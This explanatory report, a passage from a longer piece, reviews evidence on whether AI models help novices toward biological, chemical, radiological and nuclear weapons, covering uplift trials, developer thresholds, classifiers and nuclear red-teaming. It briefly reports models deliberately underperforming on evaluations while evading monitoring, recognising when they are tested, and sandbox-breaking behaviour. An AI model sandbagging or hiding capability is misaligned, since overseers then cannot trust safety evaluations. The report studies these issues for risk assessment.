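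Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should concentrate on how models change people's behaviour and should not aim for statistical significance, because people and laboratories vary too much. Detailed observation does help to explain a result, as the later work on the cloning task shows. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a rough estimate of how much it helps, and observing ten people closely can't provide one.

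They also recommended choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that any uplift is easy to see. Their own task was too easy by this standard. Active Site's core sequence was hard enough, since only 5 of 76 people in the control group finished it, but the result was unclear because hardly anyone with a model finished either. A very hard task reveals uplift only if models make it much easier. Scoring intermediate steps separately, which both groups of researchers favoured, is a sensible protection against choosing the wrong level of difficulty.

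### Has anyone repeated the trial with newer models?

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial that compares novices using 2026 models with novices using only the internet. The age of the models in Active Site's trial is therefore probably the biggest limitation of the evidence.

The trial cost $1.9 million, which the METR post compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Finding people who could run the trial was harder than funding it, since it took a team of four more than a year. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. The post therefore suggests running large trials about every six months, separately from individual releases, to check whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide.

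Two newer benchmarks come closer to laboratory work than most written tests, but they test models working alone. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, without revealing what the scientists had decided, and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge.

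That pattern would be a problem for a novice, who probably couldn't supply the hint as an experienced scientist could. The low scores may exaggerate the weakness, though, because the criteria came from what one laboratory did, and another sensible scientist might have done something else.

The other benchmark, in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, has 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI points out that everyday laboratory work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations, whereas older tests often use the tidy images that scientists select for publication. Better scores on these tasks would make it more likely that a model could help someone with a failed experiment, but they wouldn't show whether a novice could describe the failure accurately or carry out the suggested fix.

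### How much of the barrier is tacit knowledge?

Many people explained the trial's result by saying that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't pass on in words. This argument about biological weapons is old, but it matters more now that models outperform specialists on written tests, because the models' knowledge adds much more danger if the practical skill is fairly easy to acquire.

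Romero-Severson and colleagues take the first view: lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person in biology. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, made a similar point to Hindustan Times, which reported that knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it is a skill nobody can learn from a textbook alone. *From Protocol to Pipette* concludes from the trial that lack of dexterity and unfamiliarity with equipment remain significant barriers, while barriers of knowledge and reasoning are breaking down faster.

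Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), researchers at SecureBio, think this is too reassuring. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the term lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, learn to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures in weeks to months, and learn to adapt a procedure to new conditions in months to years. In their view, only diagnosing undocumented failures takes years of experience.

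Their main claim is that the simplest routes to causing harm need only the easier skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures still work despite a fair number of mistakes.

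These examples support the claim that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills, but they are less convincing about someone working alone, because nearly all of those students had teachers, colleagues to ask, and equipment that someone else maintained. The claim about the simplest routes to harm is also hard to check in public, because supporting it in detail would require describing those routes.

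Active Site's trial provides some direct evidence, because its participants had no teachers. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say this was much higher than expected and challenges the assumption that people need a mentor to learn the skill. Their own planning figure was 53%, almost exactly the actual result, so they must have meant higher than others expected. On this task, the evidence favours Jia and colleagues.

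The researchers planned the study assuming that 58.5% of the internet-only group and 85.5% of the model group would succeed at the cloning task, but only 18% and 16% did. No other task in the core sequence fell so far short, and cloning required the most planning on a computer. The work by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that much of the model group's shortfall came from mistakes in that planning, which newer models may be able to prevent.

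But practical skill clearly mattered too. Of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan, 17 still failed. Virus production also went badly in both groups, even though participants received the virus's genetic material ready-made. Everyone also had a fully equipped laboratory with materials supplied. Someone working in secret would have to obtain the materials and set up the laboratory, and might find that harder than the laboratory work itself.

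Brent and McKelvey go further than SecureBio in their 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments have been falsely reassuring because they put too much weight on tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They use this case and past efforts to write down laboratory procedures to identify what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a language model can put those things into words. They then questioned three 2024 models about a dangerous biological procedure and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

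The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes teach himself difficult practical work. It can't show how often that happens, because people who try and fail rarely become case studies. Success with an explosive also may not carry over to living material. In the model tests, two scientists asked the questions and judged the answers, but nobody tried to follow the instructions in a laboratory. Active Site's participants had stronger models than those from 2024, and many still ended up with the wrong components. The conclusion about what models can already do therefore seems too strong, at least for people without training.

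Brent and McKelvey's point about motivation is harder to dismiss. Active Site's participants were mostly students paid by the hour. They spent at most 156 hours in the laboratory and weren't allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions. By Jia and colleagues' estimates, that is enough time to learn manual techniques but barely enough to learn to run a long procedure reliably. Anyone who spent a year on the same tasks would certainly do better, but no experiment has measured whether the extra time would help people with a model more than people without one.

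## What have developers concluded from their own tests?

A company about to release a model can't wait a year for a laboratory trial, so it has to choose safeguards using whatever evidence it can gather in a few weeks. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards before they had proof that a model would help anyone make a weapon. By late 2026 both companies had said that their newest models had reached the level that worried them. Almost all the evidence behind these decisions concerns biology, even where a company's policy refers to CBRN weapons in general.

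### From a score to a safeguard

A developer first sets a capability threshold. Anthropic's threshold in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. The company then tests whether each new model has crossed the threshold. If it has, or if the company can't tell, the company applies stronger safeguards.

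The second possibility, that the company can't tell, turned out to matter most. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it explained that most of its tests were "rule-out" tests, which are meant to show that a model falls below a threshold. If a model fails a task that any dangerous model could do, it is probably safe for now. "Rule-in" tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, are slower and more expensive because they must meet a higher standard and usually require a trial with people.

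A model can easily be too capable for its developer to clear, even though it hasn't been shown to be dangerous. A developer that reports finding uplift is describing what people achieved with a model, but one that says it can no longer rule uplift out may not have studied any people. It is saying that its tests have become too easy to clear the model.

OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 found gains that were not statistically significant, and some readers took that as reassurance. Under a policy that requires developers to rule out a real benefit, the same result would not have cleared GPT-4, because the data were compatible with one.

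### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic's main evidence from human participants came from a small trial in which contractors wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 participants and up to two days to work. The control group had basic internet resources. The other participants also had Claude, without its safeguards and with its research tools switched on. Specialists at Deloitte, a consultancy, scored the plans against a detailed marking scheme.

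The internet-only group averaged 25% of the marks, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported that the Sonnet 4 group scored 1.70 times as high as the internet-only group, and the Opus 4 group 2.53 times as high. In an earlier round, the ratio for the group with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated marking scheme.

These are ratios of average marks, so a ratio of 2.5 does not mean that two and a half times as many people succeeded. Every participant, with or without Claude, made critical mistakes in the plan. If Deloitte had counted only plans free of critical mistakes, all the groups would have scored zero. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, a post from September 2025, Anthropic added that people with the Claude 4 models had made substantially fewer critical mistakes than the control group.

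Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

The groups seem too small to show that the Opus 4 ratio of 2.53 was reliably below the limit of 2.8. The control group averaged 25%, so a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to an average of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's score. Anthropic attached a margin of 13 points to both averages but did not say what it represents. If it is the spread between individual participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If it is the margin of error for the average, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include 2.8. Under the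 first interpretation, Anthropic would have needed more than 100 people in each group to show that a ratio of 2.53 was reliably below the limit.

Even perfect plans could not have reached the upper limit, a ratio of 5, because five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the gap between the two averages, which could be at most 75 points. The trial could clear a model, but its ratio could not have shown that a model had crossed the threshold.

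Anthropic combined the trial with several tests of the models working alone. The table shows some of these tests alongside the limits Anthropic had set. The scores on the two long virology tasks allow for five attempts.

| Test | Limits | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, ratio to internet only | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant risk from 5 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Cleared below 50%; over the threshold above 80% | 55% | 83% |
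| Second long virology task | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge, questions answered better than experts | Threshold at 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

The results were mixed. Opus 4 passed the upper limit on one long task, which by itself would have counted as evidence that it had crossed the threshold. But on the knowledge questions it scored slightly below two older Claude models, which had both scored 18. Anthropic considered those scores unreliable because people had marked the answers by hand. It also set aside the Virology Capabilities Test, on which even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the human experts.

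Deloitte's staff also spent three days red-teaming the models. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, though it still made mistakes that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and described the decision as a precaution. These safeguards include classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. The company released Sonnet 4 with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

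The case for clearing Sonnet 4 was weaker than the case for not clearing Opus 4. Sonnet 4's scores on both long virology tasks fell in the middle range, where Anthropic's rule called for more testing. Anthropic correctly described the model as below the upper limit, but that doesn't rule out its having reached the threshold. The planning trial supplied some of the missing evidence, though its participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released.

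Although the threshold covered CBRN weapons, Anthropic ran its own tests only for biology. It relied on government bodies for the rest.

There was very little laboratory evidence at the time. Anthropic had run a laboratory trial with only eight people in 2024 and found no uplift, partly because all the participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on the basic tasks. It was also co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, apparently the Active Site trial that appeared in February 2026. The upper end of that trial's confidence interval was 2.62, just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8.

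Active Site's results do not show that the precaution was unnecessary. Anthropic's limit concerned acquiring a weapon, while Active Site's participants did harmless tasks that very few of them finished. Anthropic also had to decide nine months before the results came out.

### OpenAI's rating without definitive evidence

In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI chose to treat it as High in biology and chemistry, its rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and activated the corresponding safeguards. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice this much help.

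OpenAI then applied the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, recorded an edit to OpenAI's page about the model in September 2026. The edit did not change OpenAI's admission that it lacked definitive evidence.

By July 2026 OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). A precautionary rating tends to spread like this. Once a company's written tests are too easy to rule out the risk from its best model, they will soon be too easy to rule it out for its cheaper ones, and lowering the rating would probably require a trial with people. An outsider can therefore learn little from the rating about how much any one model helps.

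OpenAI changed its wording in November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol and determined that both "meet" the High threshold in biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post that quotes the system card at length, thezvi notes that scores on the biology tests for that level had slipped slightly. The biology evidence discussed in the post includes no new trial with novices. OpenAI's language seems to have become firmer without stronger evidence about novices, perhaps because the company had stopped hedging about something it had assumed for 16 months.

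OpenAI has also begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical, its highest level, by working through four representative scenarios in detail. thezvi doubted that GPT-6.2 had reached that level but wasn't confident.

### Anthropic's two thresholds in 2026

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It held this judgement "with some uncertainty".

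Saying that a model has CB-1 capabilities is a stronger claim than Anthropic made about Opus 4. Anthropic said only that it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached a different threshold, which describes much the same group of people as CB-1.

Anthropic's assessment of how much its models could help more capable attackers has changed. In June 2026, it said in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it still judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold. Both can be true, because a model could save a well-funded team a lot of time without replacing the team's best scientist.

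But a year earlier Anthropic had described its next level, ASL-4, as the ability to substantially uplift moderately resourced state programmes, and had given speeding up existing work as one example. By that description, the June finding might have been enough for ASL-4. Anthropic had said in 2025 that its work on ASL-4 was preliminary and that it might revise it, so it didn't necessarily make the change to avoid an awkward result. Because of the change, readers can't compare "below the higher threshold" in 2025 with "below CB-2" in 2026.

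The phrase may have changed meaning even within 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons among the company's recent policy changes.

### The safeguards that follow

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and that Claude Opus 5 answers instead.

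Safeguards this broad also block a lot of harmless work. Crossing a threshold commits a company to having safeguards but doesn't determine how much ordinary biology they should block. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic maintains that its safeguards are just as robust.

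Models with the same rating can also have safeguards of very different strength. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk biology requests SecureBio gave it, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of the safe requests correctly, so its safeguards interfered with very little legitimate work.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a larger lapse, which testers caught before release. With its biological classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with full safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, so the lapse would probably have made no difference to ordinary users, only to anyone who found a way past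 the classifiers.

### What other companies have published

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. It listed none for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The institute presumably left out older models, since OpenAI and Meta had both run trials in 2024.

That left no published measurement of what people could do with Google's or xAI's models compared with a search engine. Google did report Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on a version of the virology test, but without a human baseline.

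Amazon has since run a study covering all four CBRN domains, more than any of the earlier studies covered. The table lists it alongside tests by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Reflection. Most of the tests in the table concern biology.

| Developer and model | Compared with | Participants | Result | Conclusion or decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Internet only | Groups of 8 to 10 | 42% of marks, against 25% | Below the threshold; ASL-2 safeguards |
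| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Internet only | Groups of 8 to 10 | 63% of marks, against 25% | Threshold not ruled out; ASL-3 safeguards |
| Amazon (2026) | Public tools only | People writing plans with or without a model | Experts rated many model-assisted plans highly in all four domains | Material uplift in one domain |
| Meta, Code World Model (2026) | Similar open models | None | No better than the other models | Passed the comparison |
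| Reflection, Beam (2026) | Kimi K3, a rival model | Ten novices per model | No significant difference | No material uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) | Estimates of the work without the model | 16 in each of two scenarios | No submission above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Below CB-2 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | Specialists' scores and earlier models | Two experts in one exercise | Mixed | High, but not Critical |

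### What has replaced the internet-only control?

Much of the evidence in the newest system cards comes from models working alone and from expert judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides its biology tests into those for the High level, those for the Critical level, and additional assessments. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several tests that were new to him.

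In one test, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra predict whether an experiment would support a hypothesis. It used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model couldn't have seen the answers. Another test measured whether the model could invent new methods in computational biology. In a third, a company called Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out without human direction. OpenAI said it didn't yet have a threshold for a worrying result on that test.

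OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try a version of the model without safeguards. They posed as a non-specialist looking for dangerous ideas and made short, open-ended requests. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats.

According to thezvi, Sequitur found large improvements. SecureBio found that scores on the virology test rose by about three percentage points to 61%, while scores on molecular biology and rare specialist knowledge fell. These outside assessments could both be right, because a model could get better at running a laboratory project without having more original ideas. But none of these tests included a comparison group using only the internet.

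OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists eight biology tests for a life sciences model. Four are sets of questions about laboratory work, virology and biological risk, and the rest mostly involve predicting biological results.

Anthropic still studies people, but its latest exercise compared their work with estimates of what they could have done without the model. thezvi quotes the November results for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

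Fifteen working days is about 120 hours, so if the graders were right, the model made the work seven or eight times as fast. But nobody did the work without the model for comparison. The increase since Opus 5.5 is also hard to interpret, because a longer or more polished submission takes longer to reproduce even if it is no more useful. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model may largely have helped people produce poor plans faster. Anthropic noted that the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

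### What does a developer lose without a control group?

Amazon's study showed that expert ratings alone can make a model's contribution look much broader than a comparison with public tools would. Forecasts can also mislead. Before the Active Site trial, experts greatly overestimated how many people would finish, both with and without models. The people estimating how long a plan would take without Mythos 5.2 had an easier task because they could see the finished work, but they were still guessing about something they hadn't observed.

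A company's stated baseline also means less when its tests have no control group. OpenAI's policy is to measure a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and in 2025 Anthropic used those available in 2023. Comparing a new model with specialists or with a recent model doesn't measure how much it adds to either baseline.

Lack of time explains only part of this. SecureBio had 18 days between first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, far too short for a trial like Active Site's. But Anthropic's participants needed only two days to write their plans. Recruiting participants and marking the plans would take longer, but a planning trial should be possible around most releases.

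A more likely reason is that another novice trial would rarely change what the company does. Anthropic has said that its models have CB-1 capabilities, and OpenAI has rated its own High, so both will apply the safeguards whether the ratio is 2 or 6. Both now focus on CB-2 and Critical, where the main worry is trained people doing something new, so a beginner with a search engine is the wrong comparison. This is a reasonable use of a testing budget, but it leaves governments and the public, who may want to know how large the uplift is, with much older numbers.

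For these higher levels, the companies are again relying on showing that a model has not reached a threshold, which has become harder to do with confidence. A low score is evidence of low capability only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it. Help Net Security describes a similar increase in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

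thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2's weak results in biology came from this sort of underperformance. That is possible, but small falls on some tests and small rises on others are also what one would expect from chance and from changes in training. The problem doesn't affect the lower thresholds much, because a model can't fake a high score by holding back. It does weaken the case that a model is below CB-2 or Critical, and adding an internet-only control wouldn't fix it, since people working with a model that held back would do worse too.

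## What is known about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons?

Outside biology, only two public controlled studies appear to have tested whether models give people more help than the internet does. Meta's Llama 3 trial, which included chemical attacks, found no significant uplift. The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues covered all four CBRN domains and confirmed a material advantage in only one, so it confirmed none in at least two of the chemical, radiological and nuclear domains. The rest of the evidence consists of question sets, expert opinion and government tests whose results are secret.

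Developers concentrate on biology because they think a biological attack could do the most damage. Anthropic says it started there because of the potential consequences, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) cites the scale of harm. Potential damage is a sensible basis for deciding what to test first, but it isn't evidence of how much a model would help with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

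### Who tests what?

| Developer | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | What the developer has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (2026) | Plans written with a model or with public tools alone | Same method | A material advantage in one of the four domains |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | Plans written with a model or with the internet alone | Not in the trial | No significant uplift, without scores |
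| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questioning led by experts | Below its early-warning level for CBRN as a whole |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Multiple-choice questions | No tests | Chemistry scores |
| Anthropic, Claude (2024–2026) | Questioning by a few experts | Tests by a US government agency | Brief chemistry findings, no nuclear ones |

The Google entries come from the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry together, but the institute listed only biology tests for it. Meta said experts had designed tests for Llama 4 but gave no details. The institute found no mention of biological or chemical tests for the models it examined from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

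The institute also recorded that Anthropic had done no internal or external chemical testing for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since begun publishing a small amount of such testing.

### Chemistry

Google and xAI both used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions meant to stand in for hazardous knowledge. With its safeguards removed, the version of Grok 4 that xAI sells to software developers answered 83% of the chemistry questions and 87% of the biology questions correctly. The version on xAI's website scored 85% and 88%.

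These scores don't show that Grok 4 is weaker in chemistry, because the two sets contain different questions and one may be harder. xAI gave human experts' scores for two other biology tests, and Grok 4 scored well above them. It gave none for chemistry, so readers can't compare Grok 4's 83% with what a chemist, or a beginner with a web browser, would score.

In April 2026 Anthropic had two specialists in defence against chemical weapons red-team Claude Mythos Preview, and reported that their findings mirrored those of its biology testers, who had found the model very good at drawing together published work and poor at anything that called for a new approach. Anthropic described only the two experts' testing for chemistry, while for biology it also had a planning trial and several automated tests.

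The results for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September were more mixed. Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search and 3 meant help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Two chemistry experts put the model at about the level of a knowledgeable expert. A third chemistry expert considered it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. The biology experts' median was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time.

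If the three chemists' scores were 3, 3 and 0, their median was 3, which is higher than biology's median, but their average was 2, which is no higher than biology's median. Three people are too few to show which comparison is right, especially when one disagrees completely with the other two. The third expert may have tried something harder, or may have known the literature so well that nothing in the answers was new.

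This scale is better than most because it asks experts to compare the model with a search, but the experts had to estimate what a search would have found. Anthropic doesn't describe a control group of chemists who worked without the model. Its automated tests for Mythos 5.1 all concerned biology, although both of its thresholds also cover chemical weapons. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers encouraged the company to run more evaluations with people and commission independent risk assessments.

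There is no good public evidence that models help more or less with chemistry than with biology. Meta found no significant effect in either, and Anthropic's experts gave broadly similar accounts of both. A large difference could still exist, because no published chemistry study was likely to detect it.

### Why is the nuclear record so thin?

Much of the knowledge behind nuclear weapons is classified. To test whether a model can supply it, someone has to write questions with classified answers and then grade the model's responses. A company can't lawfully do either on its own. Publishing the results would also confirm classified information if they showed that a model had answered a particular question correctly.

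A company can still test how well a model handles open information. Google's experts and Amazon's participants did something like this for nuclear and radiological weapons. Such tests can show whether a model helps someone organise public information, but they can't show whether it has derived non-public information unless the person marking the answers already knows that information.

xAI decided not to evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities at all. It argued that government restrictions make it unlikely that models train on the relevant information, and that monitoring and controls make nuclear materials hard to get. In December 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) went a bit further, concluding from "assessments to date" that its models don't substantially increase the likelihood of misuse. The framework describes no test behind this conclusion, so the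 assessments may have consisted of the same argument.

The argument about materials is fairly strong when applied to weapons, but it doesn't show whether a model improves access to information. The argument about training data covers only secrets, and a model could also help by collecting and explaining public facts, as models evidently do in biology.

Both arguments also fit nuclear weapons better than radiological ones. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so the secrets of bomb design matter much less. Radioactive materials also have many civilian uses. There is probably less public evidence about radiological weapons than about any of the other three types. Developers tend to mention them together with nuclear weapons and then discuss only nuclear weapons.

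### Anthropic and the nuclear agency

Because some nuclear weapons information is secret, Anthropic had people with authorized access to it test its model. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The agency was due to continue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until February 2025.

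After a year of this, the two sides started building a classifier that would pick out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons and leave alone those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic announced it in August 2025. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how they divided the work:

1. NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of warning signs, at a level of classification that allowed it to show the list to Anthropic.
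2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, so that it didn't have to give the agency any users' conversations.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right, and Anthropic refined it in response.

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

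These figures imply that roughly 73% of the test prompts were worrying, because the classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of worrying prompts it missed, and those made up 3.8% of all prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the total at more than 300, so perhaps 80 were harmless. No false alarms among 80 prompts is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%.

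Almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 conversations are worrying, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag about 100 harmless conversations along with 9 or 10 worrying ones. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

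Anthropic says the classifier works well in practice, but it hasn't published detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic. Its one example of success is that the classifier caught some of the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Their prompts were deliberately worrying, so they were presumably easier to catch than prompts from someone trying to hide what they want.

None of this measures uplift. The classifier recognises what a conversation is about, and it would flag a request for weapons information whether Claude's answer was brilliant, useless or copied from an encyclopedia. Anthropic's account includes nothing about how much Claude knew or whether it told the agency's experts anything they found alarming. There may be good reasons for that. But the public can't tell from the existence of a safeguard whether the testers found a danger or Anthropic was just being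 careful. (It also said it would share the method with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum.)

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks the classifier is more for show than for protection. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* gives her argument that a model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

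She has a point about secrets, because a filter can't protect secrets that a model doesn't know, and Anthropic has published nothing to show that Claude knows any. But her objection, like xAI's defence, seems to overlook the help a model could give with public material. NNSA was in a position to find out whether Claude can give such help with nuclear weapons.

### The Homeland Security assessment of 2024

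The main public assessment by the US government has the same gap. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on AI models that might pose CBRN risks. The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the report in late April 2024, and MeriTalk reports that the department released the 24-page document that June.

The report warned that wide access to advanced AI might increase attackers' "ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team*, 2024). According to Digital Policy Alert, it also noted that developers had their own systems for evaluation and red-teaming but took different approaches. Its recommendations included agreement between government agencies, guidelines for handling sensitive scientific data, and legal protection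 for people who report problems. None of these recommendations was enforceable (Defense One, 2024).

In *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, told Nover why a report about four kinds of weapon dealt mainly with chemical and biological ones. She said AI-assisted work in chemistry and biology was further along, and some models already contained relevant information in those fields. The Department of Energy was also writing a separate, classified report on radiological and nuclear threats.

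Callahan said that studying AI more closely had made her less worried, partly because physically making such weapons remained hard. That was a reasonable view in mid-2024, but it came before the first reasoning models, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about the models of 2026. RAND's *Mitigating Risks at the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*, another assessment made in response to the same order, also covered only chemical and biological weapons.

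### Why can't the biology results stand in for the rest?

The trials have been in biology, and their results may not apply to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Besides information, an attacker needs materials, somewhere to work and a way past any government controls, and these obstacles vary a great deal between fields.

A model could double the share of people who can write a workable plan, from 10% to 20%, in two different fields and still add far more successes in one than in the other. For example, half of the people with a plan might be able to get the materials and facilities in the first field, but only one in a thousand in the second. The risk ratio would be 2 in both, but the model would add 5 successes for every 100 people in the first field and 1 for every 10,000 in the second. These numbers are invented and assume that the model helps only with planning, but nuclear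 weapons are clearly more like the second case.

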